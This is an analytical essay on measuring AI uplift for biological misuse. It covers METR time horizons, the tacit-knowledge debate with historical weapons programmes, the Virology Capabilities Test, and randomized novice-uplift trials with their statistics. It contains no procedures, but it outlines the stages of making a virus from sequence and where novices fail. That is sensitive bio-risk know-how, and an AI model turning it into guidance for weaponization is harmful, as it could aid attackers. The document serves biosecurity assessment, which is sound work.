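The best-known general measure of this kind is the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR first estimates how long human experts take over each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

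P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. An attacker who can't risk a mistake should care more about the 99% time horizon, which METR does not report because measuring it would take many more tasks.

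Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for 16 hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The experts who set the human times were new to the material, so someone familiar with the project would be faster.

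By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too short for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its record that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered newer public models in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the latest values, which are that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

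In the same update, the models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether software horizons carry over to biology

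METR gives no horizon for biology in its main record. In follow-up work on other fields, it found that horizons showed similar exponential growth but were at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is jaggedness, where a system is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look similar.

If the growth rate in software carries over to biology but the level doesn't, a low score in biology may not stay low for long. Suppose that the software horizon is 40 hours and the horizon for some kind of biological work is a hundredth of that, or 24 minutes. Closing a hundredfold gap takes about 6.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the biological horizon would reach 40 hours in about two years. It would take longer if growth is slower in biology, which is quite possible where nobody can check the work automatically.

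Even within AI research, test results and everyday work differ widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Results also varied by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

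These figures put the 50% point for real work at around two to four hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI estimated both task lengths and success rates from work inside the company. Its agents are also improving quickly. Their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March. Naam's objection is a good reason not to apply METR's figure directly to a biological project, but it doesn't show that progress in real work has stalled.

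Results from ABC-Bench suggest that software ability carries over when the biological task is mostly code. Experts typically spent about five hours on each task and still scored poorly, so METR would probably class these as tasks of several hours or more. Leading models did well on them, as expected from their time horizons on software tasks. In the RAND study, models had more trouble choosing a tool for a particular goal and combining data from several sources.

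Feedback can also be slower in laboratory work. A software agent can test a change in a minute, so 30 rounds of correction take half an hour. If each round needs a three-day experiment, 30 rounds take three months. An agent that succeeds through rapid trial and error would lose much of its advantage, unless it could predict the results well enough to need fewer rounds.

A biological time horizon would need its own tasks. Researchers could time experts on computer-based biology tasks of different lengths, letting them use their normal tools, and then give agents the same tasks. They would need to report results separately for tasks that a program can mark and tasks that need an expert's judgement. If agents' progress matched their progress in software only on the program-marked tasks, METR's measure could give early warning that agents were becoming able to operate biological tools, but it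 would be a poor guide to whether they could decide what to design.

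## Weighing the argument from tacit knowledge

An AI agent can run software by itself, but most laboratory work still needs a person to carry it out. Sceptics of AI's danger in biology base much of their case on the tacit knowledge this work requires, which they think neither a document nor a chatbot can pass on. If they are right, advice can't replace experience however good it becomes, and the argument that danger increases with general capability fails for any task a person must do by hand.

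The idea of tacit knowledge long predates the debate over AI. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces its use in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that scientists depend on learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods. The sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later defined it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. The definition covers both unpublished know-how, which a capable model might work out, and skill that nobody can write down, which the learner has to get some other way. People on both sides of the dispute often apply evidence about one to the other.

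### Lasers that physicists could not copy from papers

The classic evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). The sociologist Harry Collins followed physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The case suited his purpose because the equipment cost no more than about £2,000 and a copy either worked or didn't. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting and telephoning a team with a working laser, or by taking on someone from one.

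These were trained physicists with the right equipment and the published papers, so their failures are a serious warning against assuming that instructions are enough. But not all the reasons they failed involve tacit knowledge. Sometimes the know-how was unpublished because the people who had it kept it back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the work and never enough for others to repeat it.

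In other cases, the experts didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining, and a team that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. Another British team filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The field had not yet discovered the right tolerance, so no expert held it as tacit knowledge, and anyone willing to experiment could find it. Collins himself accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without any help.

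Collins gave the example of solving an equation, which requires knowing how to use a symbol such as *x*. He argued that no list of rules could cover every correct use. People learn this skill through practice, and language models have learned it from examples in their training text. So a skill that nobody can write out as instructions may still be learnable from text, and a model may have such a skill without being able to explain it. The model's skill is enough for a user who only wants an equation solved, but a user who must handle a fragile sample needs to have the skill themselves.

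### Weapons programmes that had the documents

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the inventing. They set out their historical evidence for general readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

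The need for tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the Soviet delay, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, because the country also had to produce plutonium amid the destruction of the war. They also found nothing to rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. This exception matters for judging other hazards because much of the skill they documented went into weapons that a state could rely on, and an attacker with lower standards might need less of it.

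In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) credits a book by Kathleen Vogel with identifying the role of tacit knowledge in biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who collected oral histories of Cold War programmes, has developed the argument furthest. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how a Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received extensive protocols and samples but took five years to succeed. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of testing, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Staff at another plant had the same trouble with a smallpox weapon and also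 needed the designers on site.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) reports that weapons programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much they spent. An earlier article of the same name (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made matters worse because people hiding their work can't share knowledge freely.

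The staff at Stepnogorsk had training, documents, samples and the backing of a state, and they still needed a teacher. A beginner working alone would start with far less. But the plant was trying to produce a weapon on a scale that a small group might never attempt. It also succeeded in the end, as did the Soviet and British bomb projects. In all three cases, what the documents left out delayed the project by years but did not stop it. It remains unknown whether an AI adviser that is always available could shorten such delays, and evidence from programmes that predate such advisers cannot settle the question.

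History is also a poor guide to how often people will try. Adalja recalls that a US commission predicted in 2008 that an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No biological attack on that scale occurred. Ouagrham-Gormley's account could explain this, but so could a shortage of people who wanted to carry one out.

### What words, pictures and video can carry

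The historical cases combine several kinds of tacit knowledge, and AI's prospects differ for each.

| Kind | Example | What text, images or video can carry | What a beginner still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill | Moving small volumes of liquid without damaging the contents | Video shows the movement but not the pressure or feel | Practice |
| Perceptual judgement | Noticing that a sample looks or smells wrong | Photographs carry much of what is visible, but nothing carries a smell | The sense that something deserves attention |
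| Unwritten detail | A correction that never reached the published method | Text can carry all of it once someone writes it down | Someone, or a model, to supply it |
| Habits of a working team | Knowing whose result to trust and when to start again | Very little, because no single member has all of it | Time spent working together |

In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Abi Olvera argues for the importance of bodily skill and perception. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn as apprentices by failing repeatedly under someone with years of experience. Someone following written instructions to handle a liquid gently must still judge how gently, which depends on the material, the volume and the instrument. Experienced researchers also notice a slight cloudiness or a faint smell before any instrument shows a problem. Beginners in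 an improvised laboratory might watch their cultures fail for weeks without knowing why.

Her own figures suggest that bodily skill is easier to acquire than the comparison with surgery implies. She reports that students sometimes try a liquid transfer more than 50 times before it works, but 50 attempts at a short task take days, not years. Video also seems to teach some of the skill, since participants in both arms of Active Site's laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

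Perceptual judgement is harder to classify. A model can assess a photograph, but a beginner who sees nothing wrong has no reason to take one. Olvera mentions AI systems that monitor a person's technique on video and respond while the person works. Such a system could point out a problem the user had not noticed, though it would miss whatever the camera can't record.

Team habits are the kind of tacit knowledge a model is least able to supply. Ouagrham-Gormley describes knowledge that belongs to a group as a whole and tends to disappear when the group breaks up, even if every member is still working. She argues that repeating past work requires this communal knowledge as well as personal skill and organisational practices, so no individual could have everything required. Her argument is persuasive for a programme with hundreds of staff and several sites. It is less persuasive for a small project,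 which may not need to recreate a large one's habits, because many of them exist to coordinate people the small project doesn't have.

### The argument that the barrier is overrated

Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge strictly, so that it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, such as choosing among alternatives and dealing with unexpected problems, and argue that a model could put guidance on each into words.

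Brent and McKelvey's historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal scientific training, who taught himself the necessary chemistry largely from the internet and built a working bomb. His notes show that beyond following instructions, he had to adapt to practical constraints and repeatedly solve problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than ordinary laboratory work with animal viruses. They also questioned three language models from 2024 about a virological test case and judged the models' guidance accurate.

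One success shows that a determined amateur can acquire difficult skills alone, but not how often amateurs succeed, because those who gave up or failed seldom leave a record. The inference from chemistry to biology is also open to doubt. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually makes little difference to a chemist, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and ruin a culture. Experts judged the models' written answers, but no beginner tried to act on them.

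The man also succeeded without a language model, which is less helpful to the claim that AI raises the danger. If the internet and persistence were enough, the barrier was already lower than many people assumed, and AI has less of it left to remove. The absolute danger would then be higher than sceptics think, but AI might add less to it than Brent and McKelvey fear.

Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio in October 2026, make a more careful version of the argument. They object to treating everything from basic liquid handling to the diagnosis of novel failures as one barrier, and they estimate how long each ability takes to learn:

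- Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it.
- Running a whole procedure, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented takes years.

This list explains much of the disagreement. The three years of adaptation at Stepnogorsk belong near the difficult end, and so do most of Ouagrham-Gormley's examples. Jia and colleagues accept that such expertise is a real obstacle for novices, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which would put it at the easy end. Readers outside the field can't check that claim, because the evidence for it would be hazardous. The claim rests on the judgement of scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

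They cite figures that anyone can check to support the claim that basic skills are common. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. Most of these people learned with teachers and working equipment, however, so the figures show that the skills can be taught but are weaker evidence that someone could learn them in secret. A reader with laboratory experience, commenting below Olvera's essay, likewise thought that she had exaggerated slightly and that a first-year science student knows enough for many of the tasks she describes.

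### Putting laboratory judgement into questions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the main attempt to measure such knowledge, the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. The test covers methods with legitimate uses and leaves out a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

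The experts averaged about 22% on questions matched to the areas they said they knew best. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the full test in 2025 and beat 94% of the experts on their own sets of questions. By May 2026, Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, about the level of teams of top virologists.

An expert score of 22% is strange, because these virologists run successful experiments for a living. Each correct answer represents a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus. It suggests that models do better because they are trained on papers, forums and patents from across the field. At the bench, though, experts don't have to guess the consensus, because they can ask colleagues, try something and look at the result. If a virologist can score badly and still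 do the work well, it is also uncertain how much a model with a high score would improve somebody else's work. A few of the answers may also be debatable, since SecureBio found questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' key.

It is also unclear whether the test measures tacit knowledge at all. *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter summary, describes the questions as requiring tacit knowledge that people can't easily find by searching. But something can be absent from the web merely because nobody has posted it. If one virologist can write out the problem and its answer, and another can check them, then at least the answer is explicit, and by Brent and McKelvey's definition it stopped being tacit once it was written down.

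That definition leaves something out, though. A doctor may recognise a disease from a scan at a glance without being able to explain how. An examiner can mark the diagnosis right or wrong without learning how the doctor reached it. The virology test can also detect a judgement that nobody knows how to explain, provided that the image and description contain enough to support it. For diagnosis, a correct answer may be all that matters, because the user doesn't need to learn how to find it.

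The test therefore covers unwritten detail fairly well and visual judgement in part, but not physical skill or the habits of a team. Olvera doubts that it captures enough tacit knowledge to predict success in a real laboratory. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some familiarity with the subject, but replies that manuals, tutorials and AI models can bring a learner to the point where they get stuck.

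Beginners lose much of the help even when someone else has written the question. Hindustan Times describes a Scale AI study in which novices who took the virology test with language models scored 28%, more than unaided experts but far less than the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored alone. Some of the difference may be because the novices had older models. The rest must come from how they used the answers, for instance by rejecting a correct one or failing to pursue a doubtful one.

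### Whether AI mainly helps people who already have skill

Ouagrham-Gormley sees a basic paradox in the fact that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. She adds that even correct instructions don't give the reader the skill to carry them out or adjust them to local conditions. Experts are better able to interpret the advice, but they still have to test it in the laboratory.

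The paradox is strongest where errors stay hidden. A beginner can't judge advice by reading it but can often judge it by the result, if the result comes quickly and is easy to see. An error that shows up within an hour wastes an hour, but one that appears only at the end of a long process may ruin the whole project, and the beginner won't know which step to blame. The paradox also weakens as models make fewer mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind Active Site's trial, told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent one kind of plausible but wrong answer that had misled his participants.

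If people need experience to use advice, AI may amplify expertise more than it replaces it. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the same outlet that people with an advanced degree in biology might be more likely to get uplift than those with no scientific background. Researchers can test this by giving AI to both beginners and experts. The gap between the two groups should widen if AI amplifies experience and narrow if AI replaces it.

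The written tests don't yet settle the matter. In Scale AI's study, novices with AI outscored experts on virology questions, but the experts had no AI, so the comparison doesn't show how the gap would change if both groups had it. Experts gained more in OpenAI's 2024 trial, which fits the amplification view, but the result was not conclusive. Torres thinks the field still lacks good data on whether AI gives the most help to people with laboratory experience or to people skilled at using AI.

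Amplification would count against the premise that a beginner with a good adviser can match a practised scientist, but it would not make AI harmless. The science graduates whom Jia and colleagues count already have many of the basic skills that a novice would spend weeks or months acquiring. Most of them lack experience of one particular kind of work, and much of that experience consists of unwritten detail, the area in which the models have done best.

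## Reading the trials with human participants

Researchers can test directly whether AI replaces experience by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet, then comparing what the two groups achieve. Three biology trials produced results that seem to conflict, but all three can be correct because the trials tested different people on different tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on Active Site's trial, found that novices with AI were no more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks. The results of a small pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory leaned towards a benefit (Romero-Severson,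 Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

### What a trial has to fix before its result means anything

An uplift figure is specific to the kind of people tested, the models they used, how long they used them, and what help the comparison group had.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
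| Participants | 57 biology novices, some with experience of testing language models | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | 10 Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Models | Several, mostly from the first half of 2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 | ChatGPT o1 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | About three days per attempt, with two attempts |
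| Success | Correct answers and working code or designs | Physical samples that met set standards | A target protein found in the sample |

Participants who are new to biology may still be skilled at using AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience writing prompts and evaluating models, which probably helped them get more from the models than an ordinary beginner would. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in using language models before dividing them into two groups, so both groups started with similar preparation.

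A trial will understate uplift if many people in its comparison group quietly use AI. Keeping that group free of AI is becoming difficult because search engines now show AI-written summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Safeguards can affect the results of these trials, as they can in any test of a model. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so filters blocking the answers do not by themselves explain the weak result. In the computer-based trial, about nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign that the models' ordinary safeguards had hindered them.

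The hardest choice in designing these trials is the standard for success. If nearly everyone in the comparison group meets it, AI has little left to improve, and if nearly everyone fails, the trial can't detect a small benefit. Researchers have to guess the difficulty in advance, and in two of these three trials they guessed wrong, setting the standard too low in one and too high in the other.

### Novices at a computer

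Zhang and colleagues, who came mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested people on eight sets of tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one long programming or design task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several models and compare the answers. Up to once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

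After statistical adjustment, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

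These are large differences on tests that specialists find hard. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people produced all the written answers, so the results are stronger evidence about those tests than about how much uplift varies between people.

Long-Form Virology was the exception. For this task, the researchers gave participants the main scientific paper behind it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to add because participants only had to read the right source, not find it. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' argument about search tools, that a model adds little once a person has the right document. But the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence for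 any single explanation.

On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who used models. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using models scored 0.253. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Yet participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

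The assisted novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. The result could also reflect a flaw in the test, because a few participants found some of the questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that set early.

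Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups. When participants said they were 100% confident, they scored about 0.45 on average with AI and about 0.35 without it, so a person acting on such answers in a laboratory would often be wrong.

### Why an odds ratio of 4.16 is not 4.16 times the accuracy

Zhang and colleagues summarise their result by saying that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The number is really an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

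odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, which converts to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18%. That is 3.6 times the starting accuracy. The paper's figures of about 5% and over 17% give a ratio of roughly 3.4, and the difference is due to rounding. The confidence interval corresponds to accuracies between about 12% and 27%.

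The gap between the two kinds of ratio widens as the starting accuracy rises:

| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy after an odds ratio of 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

Taking "4.16 times more accurate" literally would turn 30% accuracy into 125%. The product model described earlier needs the probability of completing each stage, so an odds ratio must first be converted to a probability using that stage's success rate without AI.

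The distinction between odds ratios and risk ratios also matters when comparing trials, because comparing one trial's odds ratio with another's risk ratio makes the first trial's effect look larger than it is. Active Site's trial reports its main results as risk ratios, which compare probabilities directly. In one laboratory task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8.

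### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's trial ran from June to August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About half were studying or had studied a biological subject, and a third came from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

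The participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials and were deliberately disconnected. Three formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no written method. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

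Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

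The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, as Active Site emphasises, but no single difference was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and testing more tasks makes it more likely that at least one will show a favourable result by chance.

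Because so few people finished some tasks, the researchers combined the results of all five in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure falls in that range. The probability of any benefit is about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with the interval quoted earlier of 0.69 to about 2.4. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

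The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. On 21 of the 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group, and for each task the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a small early lead can appear again at every later step. Still, AI seems to have helped people start. With another eight weeks, the AI group might have turned some of that head start into completed tasks, or they might have run into the same obstacles that stopped the internet group.

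### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio between the groups would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, turning an apparent harm into an apparent benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so this part of the trial is compatible with AI reducing success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

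The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Those forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the confidence interval, so the trial didn't refute the forecasters' view of how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. But they overestimated how high those chances would be. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, so their true completion rate is unlikely to be above about 13%, less than half the 27% predicted.

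Relative uplift and absolute danger differ here too, and the absolute figure is much better established. Even with a working laboratory, all the materials and 156 hours, few beginners using mid-2025 models could complete the sequence of tasks. Someone who also had to build the laboratory and connect the tasks would be less likely to succeed, although a determined person might improve their odds by working for longer than eight weeks.

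Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 for the core sequence, which would be an increase from 6.6% to about 12%. Because the trial would miss an effect that large almost two times in three, it can't support the claim that AI makes no difference. A similar trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

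The completions also show that multiplying average success rates can underestimate how many people finish. People had to succeed with cells before attempting to produce the virus, so completing the sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, the group averages would predict about two completions in each group, but there were four and five. These counts are small, but they are consistent with the same few capable people passing several stages. When estimating danger, the ability of those few may matter more than the average.

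### Which skills turned out to be hard

The pattern across tasks fits poorly with the usual account of tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive requires clean technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people normally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI, far more than the researchers had expected. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that basic manual skills can be learned in weeks. The result is better evidence than their count of science graduates, because most of those graduates had teachers, though the trial participants did have a professional laboratory.

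Assembling DNA was much harder, and part of that task can be done at a computer. Participants had to compare sequences and decide which pieces fit together. Hong and colleagues report that the models often invented wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The way people used AI may have limited its value too. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But neither the number of images nor the amount of text exchanged with the models predicted success with cells, so using AI more did not seem to help. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it was less useful, while people who lacked it came to think it would have helped them more.

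The trial provides little evidence on whether AI mainly helps people who already have experience. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much AI helped, but they could test this only for the cell task. Nearly all the participants were beginners, so their experience varied little.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one person without it completed all three days of work. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four.

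The results after a second attempt are harder to use. The paper reports that four of the five people in the AI group and three of the five in the internet group had succeeded by then, but its description of the internet group's attempts adds up to only two successes. A staff expert also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the pilot did not measure what novices could do alone. The researchers acknowledge this and call their study a test of methods.

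The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. An early version used a ChatGPT model with vision and speech. Its instructions for the equipment were poor and often included pressing a red button that did not exist. Participants found speech and video distracting and went back to reading text. ChatGPT o1 did not seem to invent buttons, but participants complained that its overly detailed answers slowed the work.

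Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their pilot's task had been too easy, since most people could complete it with a little help. They recommend tasks that very few people can finish without AI. Active Site's trial shows that people with AI may also fail when a task is that hard, and then researchers learn little from the final result. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into separate segments and letting everyone attempt each one, which avoids this problem because researchers can see where AI helps even when hardly anyone finishes.

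### Reading the transcripts

Completion rates in Active Site's trial may have been low because beginners lacked the skill to carry out good advice from the models, or because the advice was bad. The rates alone can't show which, but participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models were also kept. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND used these records to reconstruct what the models had told participants and what the participants did next.

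The researchers concentrated on the choice of DNA pieces for the assembly task because it was essential to success, it needed no manual skill, and the notebooks showed what each person had chosen. Participants had to find, in a bank of 17 pieces, the few that would form the two required products, and a model with enough context should have been able to help them.

The original records, as mentioned earlier, overstated how often people chose correctly. They counted any request for materials that included the right pieces, even if the person had asked for several others as well. Rodriguez and colleagues instead judged each person by the pieces they used in their last attempt, and their figures show where each failure in the AI group happened:

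| What happened in the AI group | People | Share of the 65 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 26% |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 | 42% |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 | 6% |
| Chose correctly but did not succeed | 17 | 26% |
| Succeeded | 12 | |

Only about a quarter of the failures came after the person had made a correct choice, and poor technique is the natural explanation for those. Nearly half came at a point where better advice could have corrected the person's approach.

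A person might choose wrongly because the model gave bad advice, or because they ignored good advice, left out necessary information or never asked. The transcripts help distinguish these cases because they contain the advice itself. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces and the wrong assembly method. The mid-2025 models were also much more sensitive to poorly written questions than the 2026 models, which no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes.

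This means the novices failed partly because of errors in the models, not only because they lacked experience. The next release could fix an error such as comparing two sequences incorrectly, but a better language model may not help a beginner who fails because nobody can describe the necessary movement in words. The result therefore strengthens the premise that troubleshooting by a general system can replace some experience, but it makes the trial weaker evidence about later models.

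The amount of uplift the errors concealed is less certain. Of the people who chose the right pieces and method, 41% succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the assembly task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That would be a substantial benefit, but 41% is an upper estimate, so the real gain would probably have been smaller.

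Fixing this one mistake would not have greatly raised completion of the full sequence either. Only 18% of the AI group produced the harmless virus, so even perfect advice on assembling DNA could not have raised core completion above 18%. Newer models might also give better advice on virus production, but that claim needs its own evidence.

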